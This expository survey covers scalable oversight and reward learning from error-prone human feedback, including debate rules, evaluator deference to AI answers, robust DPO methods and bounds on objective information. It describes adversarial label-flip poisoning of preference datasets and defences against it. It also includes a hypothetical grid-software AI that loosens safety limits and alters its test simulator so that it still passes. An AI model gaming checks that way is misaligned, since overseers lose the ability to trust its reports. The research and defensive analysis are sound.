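*Debate* is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human judges. Two AIs argue about a claim, and the judge only has to answer the small questions that the argument finally depends on. If the judge is systematically wrong about some of these, a debater can steer the argument towards them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a change to the rules that would tolerate a limited share of such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, though nobody knows which ones.

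In Irving's version, Alice tries to convince the judge that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may reject any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human's answer with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of rejections.

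This protects the judge from false claims. If a claim seems true only because people answer certain questions wrongly, Bob can reject those answers and substitute the correct ones, and Alice loses. He can reject all of them because, by assumption, these questions make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. But Alice also loses on some true claims. If the only evidence that a flat suits the woman is her reply to one question about noise, Bob can reject that reply even if it is correct. Alice needs separate lines of argument, so that Bob can't reject all of them at once.

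The argument then depends on the distribution $\mu$, which could be the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters put to them. Irving warns that these may be very different, and that skilled debaters could concentrate on strange questions that almost never come up in ordinary life. Those questions might all fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. Developers can at least observe which questions the debaters ask, whereas they may not know the natural distribution, but the limit on errors is an assumption in both cases.

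A complete list of rejected questions would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. To find out whether Bob rejects a question, the judge's side asks Cliff and then resets him, so that he can't adjust his replies as the debate goes on. It also tests him on random questions from $\mu$ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this. It is also unclear what the rule guarantees when the debaters' abilities are limited.

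In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but many of the important questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's replies. Irving said that where more time, expertise or teamwork makes answers more accurate, the improvement provides some evidence about $\varepsilon$ if $\mu$ is known. Otherwise, Irving suggested, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little.

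Neither option fully answers the objection. A team of experts may make the same errors as the individuals it is supposed to correct, and comparing the two would then underestimate $\varepsilon$. The other option finds the largest $\varepsilon$ that developers can handle, which may be smaller than the true error rate. Irving concedes that this would base the value on what is competitive rather than what is safe.

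Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to survive Bob's rejections. His example was a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops, judged by someone who can answer that question for any program. Bob could reject the answers to all questions that bear on this program, since those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Similarly, questions about cats are a tiny fraction of the questions people answer, so Bob could reject everything the flat-hunter says about cats. Measuring errors only over questions about cats would prevent this, but requires the stronger assumption that people are rarely wrong about cats in particular. Irving's reply did not address this point.

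Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too crude. Tired or rushed people make fairly random mistakes, while flattery and manipulation produce mistakes in a predictable direction. An adversary would find the predictable mistakes much more useful.

### Evaluators who defer to the system they evaluate

People who check an AI's answers can make systematic errors even if the AI isn't trying to mislead them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into the artificial language Lojban. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had answered 75% of them correctly. Participants knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

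For each question, participants first stated how confident they were in each option. They then read the model's answer and stated their confidence again. After about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI, they gave a final judgement. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which the same model had written to help them evaluate its answer.

The lists did not help. Participants who had them got 73% of the questions right on average, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Anyone who agreed with the model every time would have scored 75%. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one.

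Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research did find some relevant evidence. But several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. The lists may have contributed to the problem. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

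In an earlier experiment, the same team gave 192 people four questions each and let them chat freely with GPT-3.5. The participants got 69% right, significantly fewer than the 75% the model got alone. Those who also read the model's arguments for both options got 73% right, not significantly different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. The original gains may therefore have come partly from people answering what they already knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy works well as long as the model is usually right, but it doesn't help people detect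 the model's mistakes.

The interventions in these experiments were simple, and Recchia and colleagues caution that expert judges or stronger methods such as full debates might do better. The model was also merely fallible, and nobody had chosen the questions to exploit its errors. An analyst who knew which 12 answers were wrong could have asked only those questions, and a participant who always trusted the model would have got them all wrong.

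## Noisy and falsified comparisons in reward learning

Developers who train language models usually show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better, rather than asking them to list what they want. They then fit a *reward model* to many thousands of these choices. This program gives each response a score, which serves as an estimate of the objective. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. People who compare responses misread, slip and lie just as the flat-hunter does. They also make more errors when two responses are almost equal in quality, because the better one is harder to identify.

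### Errors that grow as the options converge

R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published the usual model of such choices in 1952. Each option has a reward, and only the difference $g$ between the two rewards matters. The probability that a person picks the first option is

$$P = \sigma(g), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

With no gap, she picks each option half the time. She picks the better option 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

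Near a tie, $P$ is about $1/2 + g/4$, so by the law for small edges, a choice carries at most about $0.18\,g^2$ bits about which option is better. The woman who picks the flat with a balcony 55% of the time has a gap of 0.2 and needs about 140 choices to reveal one bit. At half the gap, she would need about 550. A website that only has to find her a good flat shouldn't collect this many choices, since mixing up two flats she likes almost equally does her little harm.

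### What mistakes reveal

If the woman always picked the better flat, the website would learn the order of her preferences but not their strength. Because she makes more mistakes on close calls, the website can work out the gap from how often she picks each option:

$$g = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If she picks a balcony over a bigger kitchen 55% of the time, and a quiet street over a noisy one 92% of the time, the gaps are 0.2 and 2.4. A quiet street therefore matters about twelve times as much to her as having the balcony instead of the bigger kitchen. The website needs such ratios when no flat has everything she wants.

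The table shows how much one choice reveals about the direction of a preference, and how many choices it takes to measure its strength. The last column is calculated from the standard error of the estimated gap, which is $1/\sqrt{nP(1-P)}$ after $n$ choices.

| Picks the better option | Gap $g$ | Bits per choice about which is better | Choices needed to measure $g$ to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
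| 55% | 0.20 | 0.007 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.189 | 440 |
| 92% | 2.44 | 0.598 | 230 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.919 | 480 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.989 | 2,100 |

A more reliable person always reveals more about which option is better. But someone who is right 99.9% of the time reveals less about the size of the gap between the options than someone who is right 92% of the time, because the first person's mistakes are so rare that it takes thousands of choices to estimate their frequency.

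In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) used this effect to choose which human teacher to ask. In their model, each teacher has a rationality $\beta$ and picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\beta g)$. The learner asks the teacher whose answer is expected to improve its estimate most. They report that a less rational teacher is often the better choice, and that their method beats always asking the most rational one.

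The best teacher for estimating the reward gap $g$ between two options depends on the size of the gap. Answers are most informative when $\beta g$ is about 2.4, so a gap of 6 is best estimated from a rather careless teacher with $\beta = 0.4$, and a gap of 0.2 from a very careful one with $\beta = 12$. The learner also has to know each teacher's $\beta$ in advance, as Barnett and colleagues assume. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a teacher made a mistake because the options were close or because she is careless.

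### Differences that people overlook

A nearly even split can also mean that people missed a large difference. Two answers to a medical question may read equally well although one of them contains a dangerous error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of picking the first option as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap as the person would judge it after considering everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ measures how much attention she gives to that gap, and can vary from one comparison to the next. The term $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. The formula is motivated by the theory of *rational inattention*, in which people stop gathering information when it isn't worth the effort. The theory doesn't fully imply the formula, so Xing treats it as an assumption.

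Xing proves that at low attention the information in a label is proportional to $\beta^2$. Suppose choices split 55/45 and there is no default. The true gap between the options might be 0.2, with people noticing all of it, or 2, with people noticing only a tenth of it. In either case, identifying the better option with 95% reliability takes at least 81 labels by Xing's lower bound, and about 270 with a majority vote. If the gap is 2 and people examined the options properly, they would pick the better one 88% of the time, and a majority vote of three labels would be enough. Sending the flat-hunter to two viewings could therefore reveal more about her preferences than showing her hundreds of photographs.

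The learner cannot find out which of the two explanations is true by collecting more labels, because the choices depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$. If defaults are also unknown, any rewards can fit any choice frequencies, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about irrational people. Xing shows that, without defaults, rewards fit the data as long as they agree with the majority in every comparison. The learner can then still recover the order of options that it has compared directly, but can no longer infer how strong a preference is from the frequency of mistakes.

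Uneven attention can make the Bradley–Terry model rank options wrongly even when the majority is right for every pair. In an example adapted from Xing, a woman who has visited three flats would rank them A, B, C. When she compares them using photographs on a website, she picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because only the difference between B and C is obvious. If the website shows each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. Because each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by total wins and puts B first. Using only the majority choice for each pair would correctly put A first.

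In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but in these data they add up to 2. Xing looked for nonzero sums like this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The data covered 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. No single set of scores therefore fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is only 0.0034 bits per vote before correcting for sampling noise. The result was no longer statistically significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing also warns that combining votes from different people on different questions can create cycles even if every voter pays attention.

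The time a person takes to choose may help separate close calls from overlooked differences. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The response time added 0.035 bits about the size, which is still very little per choice, and the task involved eyesight, not preferences. Someone who overlooks an error in a medical answer may also decide quickly.

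### Labels flipped at random

Now suppose that after the person has chosen, the recorded label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the question. The learner then sees the first option win with frequency

$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P.$$

When answers are flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a 90% preference appears as 74%. The true reward gap is $\ln 9 = 2.20$, but a learner that ignores the flips estimates $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$, less than half the true value. It still ranks the two options correctly. Strong preferences shrink more than weak ones (a 99% preference loses 71% of its gap, and a 55% preference loses 40%), so the ratios between gaps are also wrong.

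Flips at a constant rate can create cycles too. If the flat-hunter prefers A to B and B to C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that she prefers A to C 99% of the time. If each answer is flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the website records 74%, 74% and 79%. Under the model, the first two figures imply 89% for the third. The excess in the Chatbot Arena votes could therefore come partly from careless clicks.

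A learner that knows $\varepsilon$ can undo the distortion:

$$P = \frac{\tilde P - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The division also magnifies sampling errors. These shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so keeping them the same size takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels for preferences near a tie. That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.3 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. When a fifth of her labels flip, the woman with the 55/45 lean needs about 385 choices per bit instead of 140.

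### Correcting the training loss

Real datasets contain few repeated comparisons, so developers can't correct frequencies one pair at a time. They have to change the *loss*, the measure of misfit that training minimises. Much recent work does this for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023 that needs no separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response $y$ to a request $x$ through the language model itself:

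$$r(x,y) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage of training, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If $g$ is now the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other, the loss for that label is

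$$\ell(g) = -\ln\sigma(g).$$

Training therefore raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. If the label is false, it does the opposite.

To correct for random flips, we look for a new loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the flips equals the loss that the true label would have given. This must hold whichever response is better:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-g) = \ell(g),$$

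$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-g) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(g) = \ell(-g).$$

Multiplying the upper equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the lower one by $\varepsilon$, and then subtracting, eliminates $\tilde\ell(-g)$ and leaves

$$\tilde\ell(g) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced this loss in 2024 as *robust DPO*. With enough data and the right $\varepsilon$, minimising it gives the same result as minimising the ordinary loss on true labels. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ makes the number of samples needed grow in the same way as before.

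An older variant, conservative DPO, uses $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(g) + \varepsilon\ell(-g)$, with the opposite sign on the second term. This makes the model more cautious but does not undo the flips. With an observed frequency of 74% and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the minimum is at 64%, even further from the true 90%.

Training with robust DPO can diverge when $\varepsilon$ is set too high. If labels favour one response 90% of the time and the learner assumes a flip rate of 0.2, the correction gives $P = 0.7/0.6$, which is more than 1. No finite gap fits, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The same happens with any pair that has a single label if the model is flexible enough to fit that pair separately, because its observed frequency is 100%. By contrast, overestimating the flip rate did little harm in the halving strategy.

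### Discounting labels that the model finds implausible

Newer methods reduce the influence of labels that look false. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) require that a flipped label's influence on the trained model fall to zero as the probability the model assigns to that label approaches zero. Their method, Hölder-DPO, has this property, which they call *redescending*. They prove that standard DPO and four variants, including robust DPO, lack it.

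*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a constant flip rate. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates a flip rate $\varepsilon$ for each pair from features such as response length and how predictable the text is. It then compares the observed labels with $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$ instead of $P$.

The table shows how strongly one label pushes the model towards the recorded choice. $P$ is the probability that the model gives to that choice, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and Hölder-DPO uses its default of $\gamma = 2$.

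| Loss | Model undecided ($P = 0.5$) | Model 95% sure that the label is wrong ($P = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| FA-DPO | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.38 | 0.01 |

DPO learns most from the labels that the model considers least likely. This helps when the model is wrong, but it also amplifies the effect of wrong labels. Hölder-DPO nearly ignores such unlikely labels, so it could also ignore a correct one, such as the label from a careful annotator who was the only one to notice a dangerous error in a medical answer.

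Both teams tested their methods by flipping labels in existing datasets. Xu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by AI models, from which they removed pairs with similar ratings before adding flips. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often it ranked unflipped test pairs correctly:

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
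| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 78.9% and the best competing method 66.6%.

FA-DPO did no worse at 40% than at 20%, probably because of how Xu and colleagues chose the flips. They used a formula to calculate a flip probability from each pair's features, then flipped every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. Labels of certain kinds were therefore always false, and a learner that recognises those kinds can reverse them and lose no information. FA-DPO fitted a formula of the same type, although it had only the length features. Robust DPO assumes a constant flip rate, so it could not adapt to this pattern. The measured quality of the models' responses changed much less than their accuracy. According to an AI judge, the DPO model's responses beat those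 of the model before preference training 67% of the time without added flips and 64% of the time with 40% flipped.

Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO finds the right rewards if it knows the flip rates, and the right flip rates if it knows the rewards, but they don't prove that it can learn both from the same labels. When flip rates are unknown and may exceed 1/2, the opposite rewards explain the labels equally well. In practice, the method starts with ordinary training, which favours the explanation in which most labels are right. On a second dataset, with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with this warm-up and 77–85% without it.

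Fujisawa and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, regardless of content. They then asked GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. With the 12-billion-parameter model NeMo, Hölder-DPO won 64.7% of the comparisons, DPO 60.2% and robust DPO 59.9%. Robust DPO was no better than ordinary DPO in this test, even though the flips matched its assumption of a constant rate. One possible reason is the huge increase in the number of samples needed when 40% of labels are flipped. When Xu and colleagues tested the two methods at the same rate, the better one depended on the model, the dataset and the measure.

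### Flips that an adversary chooses

An adversary needs fewer flips because he can concentrate them where they do the most damage. In a contaminated dataset, corrupting 9% of the labels was enough to hide a 55/45 preference completely. In the questioning games, an adaptive learner could lose all certainty once a third of the answers were false. Researchers in reward learning usually measure the damage instead of asking whether exact recovery is possible.

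The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, the total value lost while learning. Even with honest labels, a learner that makes $T$ choices has regret of order $\sqrt T$ in the worst case. If two options differ in value by $g$, finding the better one takes about $1/g^2$ comparisons. Each comparison loses up to $g$, so the total regret is up to about $1/g$. Regret is largest when $g$ is about $1/\sqrt T$, a gap the learner can only just detect after $T$ choices.

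Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, ask whether errors do less damage if people gradually get better at judging. In each round, the learner proposes two options, which are points in a $d$-dimensional space, and a person picks one. Her perception of the gap may be off by an arbitrary amount, but that amount must shrink at least as fast as $t^{\rho-1}$ with the number of rounds $t$, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They prove that for some objectives every learner has a regret of at least order

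$$d\,\max\{\sqrt T,\; T^{\rho}\},$$

even if it knows $\rho$.

Intuitively, an error can hide differences of about its own size, so the learner loses roughly that much in each round, and the losses add up to order $T^\rho$. If $\rho$ is at most 1/2, the errors shrink fast enough to disappear among ordinary sampling errors. At $\rho = 0.75$, her errors after 10,000 rounds are a tenth of their initial size, but $T^\rho$ is 1,000, compared with 100 for $\sqrt T$. Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors when $\rho$ is known.

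Earlier work found lower bounds of the same order for adversaries who flip labels without having to reduce their interference over time. People who improve may therefore be no easier to learn from than adversaries with the same total budget. Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint, because the earlier bounds concern different sets of options and objectives. The corruption also differs, since a small error in perception only shifts the probability of a choice, whereas a flip reverses the choice.

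Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, put an explicit budget on flips. In each of $K$ rounds, the learner tries a course of action, and a person says whether it was better than a fixed reference. For example, the flat-hunter might compare each viewing with her present flat. An adversary sees her answer and may flip it, up to $C$ times in total. The learner's goal is to do well in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. If the learner knows how its actions affect the world, its regret is at most of order

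$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac K\alpha} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ is the smallest rate at which the probability of a choice responds to the gap. It is low when some comparisons are very one-sided.

The penalty for flips grows in proportion to $C$, and it is larger when the objective focuses on rare bad outcomes. Using only the worst 5% of outcomes multiplies the term for honest learning by about 4.5 and the term for flips by 20. Over 10,000 rounds, flips start to dominate the bound at about 22 under this objective, compared with about 100 when the objective is the average outcome. Ni and Lai limit the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve features the learner has little information about, where a single false label could move the estimate furthest.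 The learner fixes each weight before it receives the label, and it must be given an upper limit on $C$.

An adversary may also attack a finished dataset. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study DPO for a simplified, log-linear model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $v$ be the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is $-\lambda(1-\sigma(g))v$ for a true label and $\lambda\sigma(g)v$ for its flipped version. The two differ by exactly $\lambda v$, whatever the model has learned so far. Before training starts, a defender can therefore calculate how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false.

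Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs that could do the most damage, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. Let $S$ be the sum of the $K$ largest impacts, $s$ the largest impact among the pairs that remain, and $N$ the size of the dataset. Whichever $K$ labels the adversary flips, the average gradient then differs from that of ordinary DPO on true labels by at most

$$\frac{Ks + S}{N} + \frac{Ks}{N-K}.$$

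The first fraction limits the harm from discarding good data, and the second limits the harm from flipped comparisons that remain. Yang and colleagues use these limits to bound how far the trained model can drift, provided training stays in a bounded region.

This guarantee alone doesn't show that trimming helps, because without trimming the flips can change the gradient by at most $S/N$, which is always smaller than the expression above. Trimming does better only if the discarded pairs would have taught the model much the same as the others, so that discarding them does far less harm than the worst case. The defender can't check this directly, because he doesn't know which labels are true.

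In the experiments, trimming sometimes did help. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels in Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons, and measured the resulting model's divergence from one trained on the true labels (zero for identical models). When they flipped the most influential pairs, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This attack suits the defence because trimming removes the pairs the attacker chose. A second attack tried to push the model towards a particular target. Against it, trimming combined with a penalty for moving far from the starting point gave a divergence of 0.118, only slightly better than 0.130 with the penalty alone.

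In these tests, the defence's $K$ was set to the exact number of flips. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards more good data. At smaller attack budgets, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The main tests used the simplified model with 384 fixed features, so they provide little evidence about full language models.

### How often the labels are wrong

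All of these corrections depend on how many labels are false, which developers can rarely observe. Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to estimate that about 25% of the labels are false in Anthropic HH, a widely used dataset of comparisons about helpful and harmless responses. This is in line with earlier reports that more than a quarter of the feedback was "inconsistent". Hölder-DPO trains a model on the labels and estimates the share of false ones from how probable the recorded choices are under that model, without asking people to judge the pairs again.

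When the true share of false labels was known, the method's estimate was not always accurate. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped at random, the method estimated 24% with its default setting. Changing the setting $\gamma$ produced estimates from 24% to 44% on the same data. With the default, 93% of the labels it flagged were false, but it flagged so few that it found only about 55% of the false ones. On a cleaner version of Anthropic HH with artificial flips, the estimates were almost exact.

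The 25% figure also includes disagreements that may not be errors. When Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the flagged pairs, they often found that both responses supplied information for a harmful request that a model should refuse. Neither response is good, so annotators who choose differently may not be mistaken. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method they tried, but this would also happen if the pairs were too ambiguous to teach the model anything.

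With a single label per comparison, we cannot tell whether disagreement comes from divided preferences or flipped labels. A quarter of the labels would contradict the majority if people were split 75/25 on every comparison, and also if everyone agreed but a quarter of the labels were flipped. As in the example of the tenants and the roof garden, repeating questions and letting people abstain would help distinguish these cases.

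Measuring a true error rate requires knowing the correct answers, as in the experiment with the bars. The fitted curve in Xing's analysis implies that people chose the wrong bar about 24% of the time when the difference was smallest and 3% when it was largest. For the smallest difference, the rate ranged from about 6% for the most accurate person to 39% for the least accurate. A single error rate for a whole dataset would hide most of this variation.

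Comparisons with an obvious answer can be used to estimate how often preference labels are flipped. If each label is flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$, even a unanimous preference will appear in only about a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels. So if 5% of annotators appear to prefer gibberish to a sensible response, about 5% of the labels are probably flipped at random. This check measures careless mistakes, but not how often annotators miss subtle errors.

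## How many bits an objective needs and a human can supply

Correcting for false labels can't recover an objective that needs more information than people can supply. The flat-hunter's ten priorities contain only 10 bits, so a few dozen unreliable answers are enough to learn them. For a powerful AI system, someone first has to work out how many bits the objective needs.

### What a safe objective must contain

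Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound on this number. In their model, a designer has a true reward function $r^*$, which gives every possible outcome a value between $-1$ and 1. It is too complex to write down exactly, so she gives the AI an approximation, $\hat r$. The AI then learns how the world works and takes whatever course of action has the highest expected $\hat r$. Three features of the model matter later:

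- $\hat r$ depends only on outcomes, not on how the AI brings them about, which is what "consequentialist" means here.
- The designer fixes $\hat r$ before the AI learns about the world.
- The AI is so capable that it always finds the best course of action according to $\hat r$.

The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ measures how many bits of information $\hat r$ contains about what the human really wants, $r^*$. If she conveys her wishes in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least that many bits.

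Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the AI with two baselines that use no information about the designer's wishes. In the first, a robot with random control settings falls over and does little harm. The best expected value achievable without that information is the *contemporary value* $V_0$, roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a random reward function and rearranges the world to suit it, and people would probably find the result worthless. The best expected value in this case is the *primordial value* $\overline V$, with standard deviation $\overline\sigma$, and both are close to zero in the situations they consider. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

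One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. The designer could correct either fault once she knew about it, but she can't list all such faults in advance.

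The main theorem says that an objective that keeps the AI above the threshold must satisfy

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger,\; \overline V + \tfrac{\overline\sigma}{2}\right), \qquad d(a,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the probability that an AI aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might be. The bound uses the outcome with the highest attainability. The factor $d$ is the number of bits needed to raise the average value of one item on a list from $b$, the average for a random choice, to $a$.

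To see where the first factor comes from, suppose the flat-hunter can't be reached on the day she needs a flat. She leaves the letting agent a ranked list, and he takes the highest-ranked flat that is still free. If each flat has a 1% chance of being free, she needs about 100 acceptable flats on the list. Similarly, the AI could end up with any of many outcomes near the top of its ranking, because each one is unlikely to be attainable. About $1/p_{\text{att}}$ top-ranked outcomes must therefore have an average true value of at least $V^\dagger$. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the designer must supply information about each one separately.

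The factor $d$ is 2.33 bits when $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.01$. The bound is then 233 bits if the attainability is one in a hundred, 2.33 million bits if one in a million, and 2.33 billion bits (about 290 megabytes) if one in a billion.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem's large bit requirement depends largely on its assumption that the values of outcomes are independent. The flat-hunter's ten priorities determine what she thinks of every flat in the city, so 10 bits are enough for a list of any length. The formula's 233 bits don't apply to her, because two flats with a lift and a balcony have related values. More generally, $I(r^*;\hat r)$ cannot exceed the entropy of $r^*$, so the theorem can require millions of bits only if the true objective contains that many. Assuming independent values for a huge number of outcomes guarantees that it does.

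Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Values are equal within a group and independent between groups, so the AI can generalise perfectly inside each group but not beyond it. The bound keeps its form, except that $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this hardly helps, because outcomes in a group are similar and so tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

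The size of the bound depends heavily on that argument. For example, a group might contain a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, in a world without chance events. If the outcomes are attainable only all together, the first factor remains a million. If each is attainable independently, the AI can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the factor drops to 1.6. Real outcomes are presumably somewhere in between. The second version also rules out learning across groups, but someone who knows that people dislike blackouts because blackouts endanger hospital patients can infer something about floods.

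The estimate for the electricity grid is also questionable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome, meaning all the system's future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of such outcomes. But $d$ depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. For $d$ to be a terabyte at $V^\dagger = 0.5$, the level of a random choice would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. If nobody cares about most of the details in the logs, far fewer bits are enough to pick out a good outcome.

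The theorem also assumes that the range of attainable outcomes carries no information about what the designer wants. But the link between actions and outcomes must carry some, because otherwise doing nothing would be worth no more than a random outcome, and there would be no gap between $V_0$ and $\overline V$. In the model, leaving the world alone turns out well, which is evidence about what people value. The AI can't use that evidence because it only maximises an objective that the designer fixed beforehand.

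Marklund and colleagues suggest removing this restriction by letting the AI keep learning about the objective by observing its surroundings, receiving feedback and asking questions. This would reduce the need for a contingency plan. If the letting agent can phone when five flats are free, the flat-hunter needs at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits to tell him which one to take.

Another remedy is to limit how hard the AI optimises. They prove that for any number of bits, however small, there is some $\hat r$ and some degree of restraint with which the AI does better than $V_0$. This requires only that some of the best uninformed actions sometimes turn out better than others. The proof uses an AI that $\hat r$ influences only very slightly, so the guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

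### What one signal can deliver

*The Alignment Bottleneck* studies how much damage is unavoidable when human feedback is limited. It models a two-stage channel, from a person's wishes to their judgement and from their judgement to their feedback. The channel can carry no more information than its lower-capacity stage.

From this, the paper derives a lower bound on the *risk*, the learner's average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. There are four steps:

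1. A person has one of $M$ equally likely targets in mind, and the learner receives one signal about it.
2. Each action suits at most one target. If that isn't the true one, the loss is at least $L$, so the risk is at least $L$ times the probability of picking the wrong target.
3. By Fano's inequality, this probability is at least $1 - (I+1)/\log_2 M$, where $I$ is the information that the signal carries about the target.
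4. The information $I$ is at most the capacity $C$ of the two stages together.

The result is

$$\text{risk} \ge L\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right).$$

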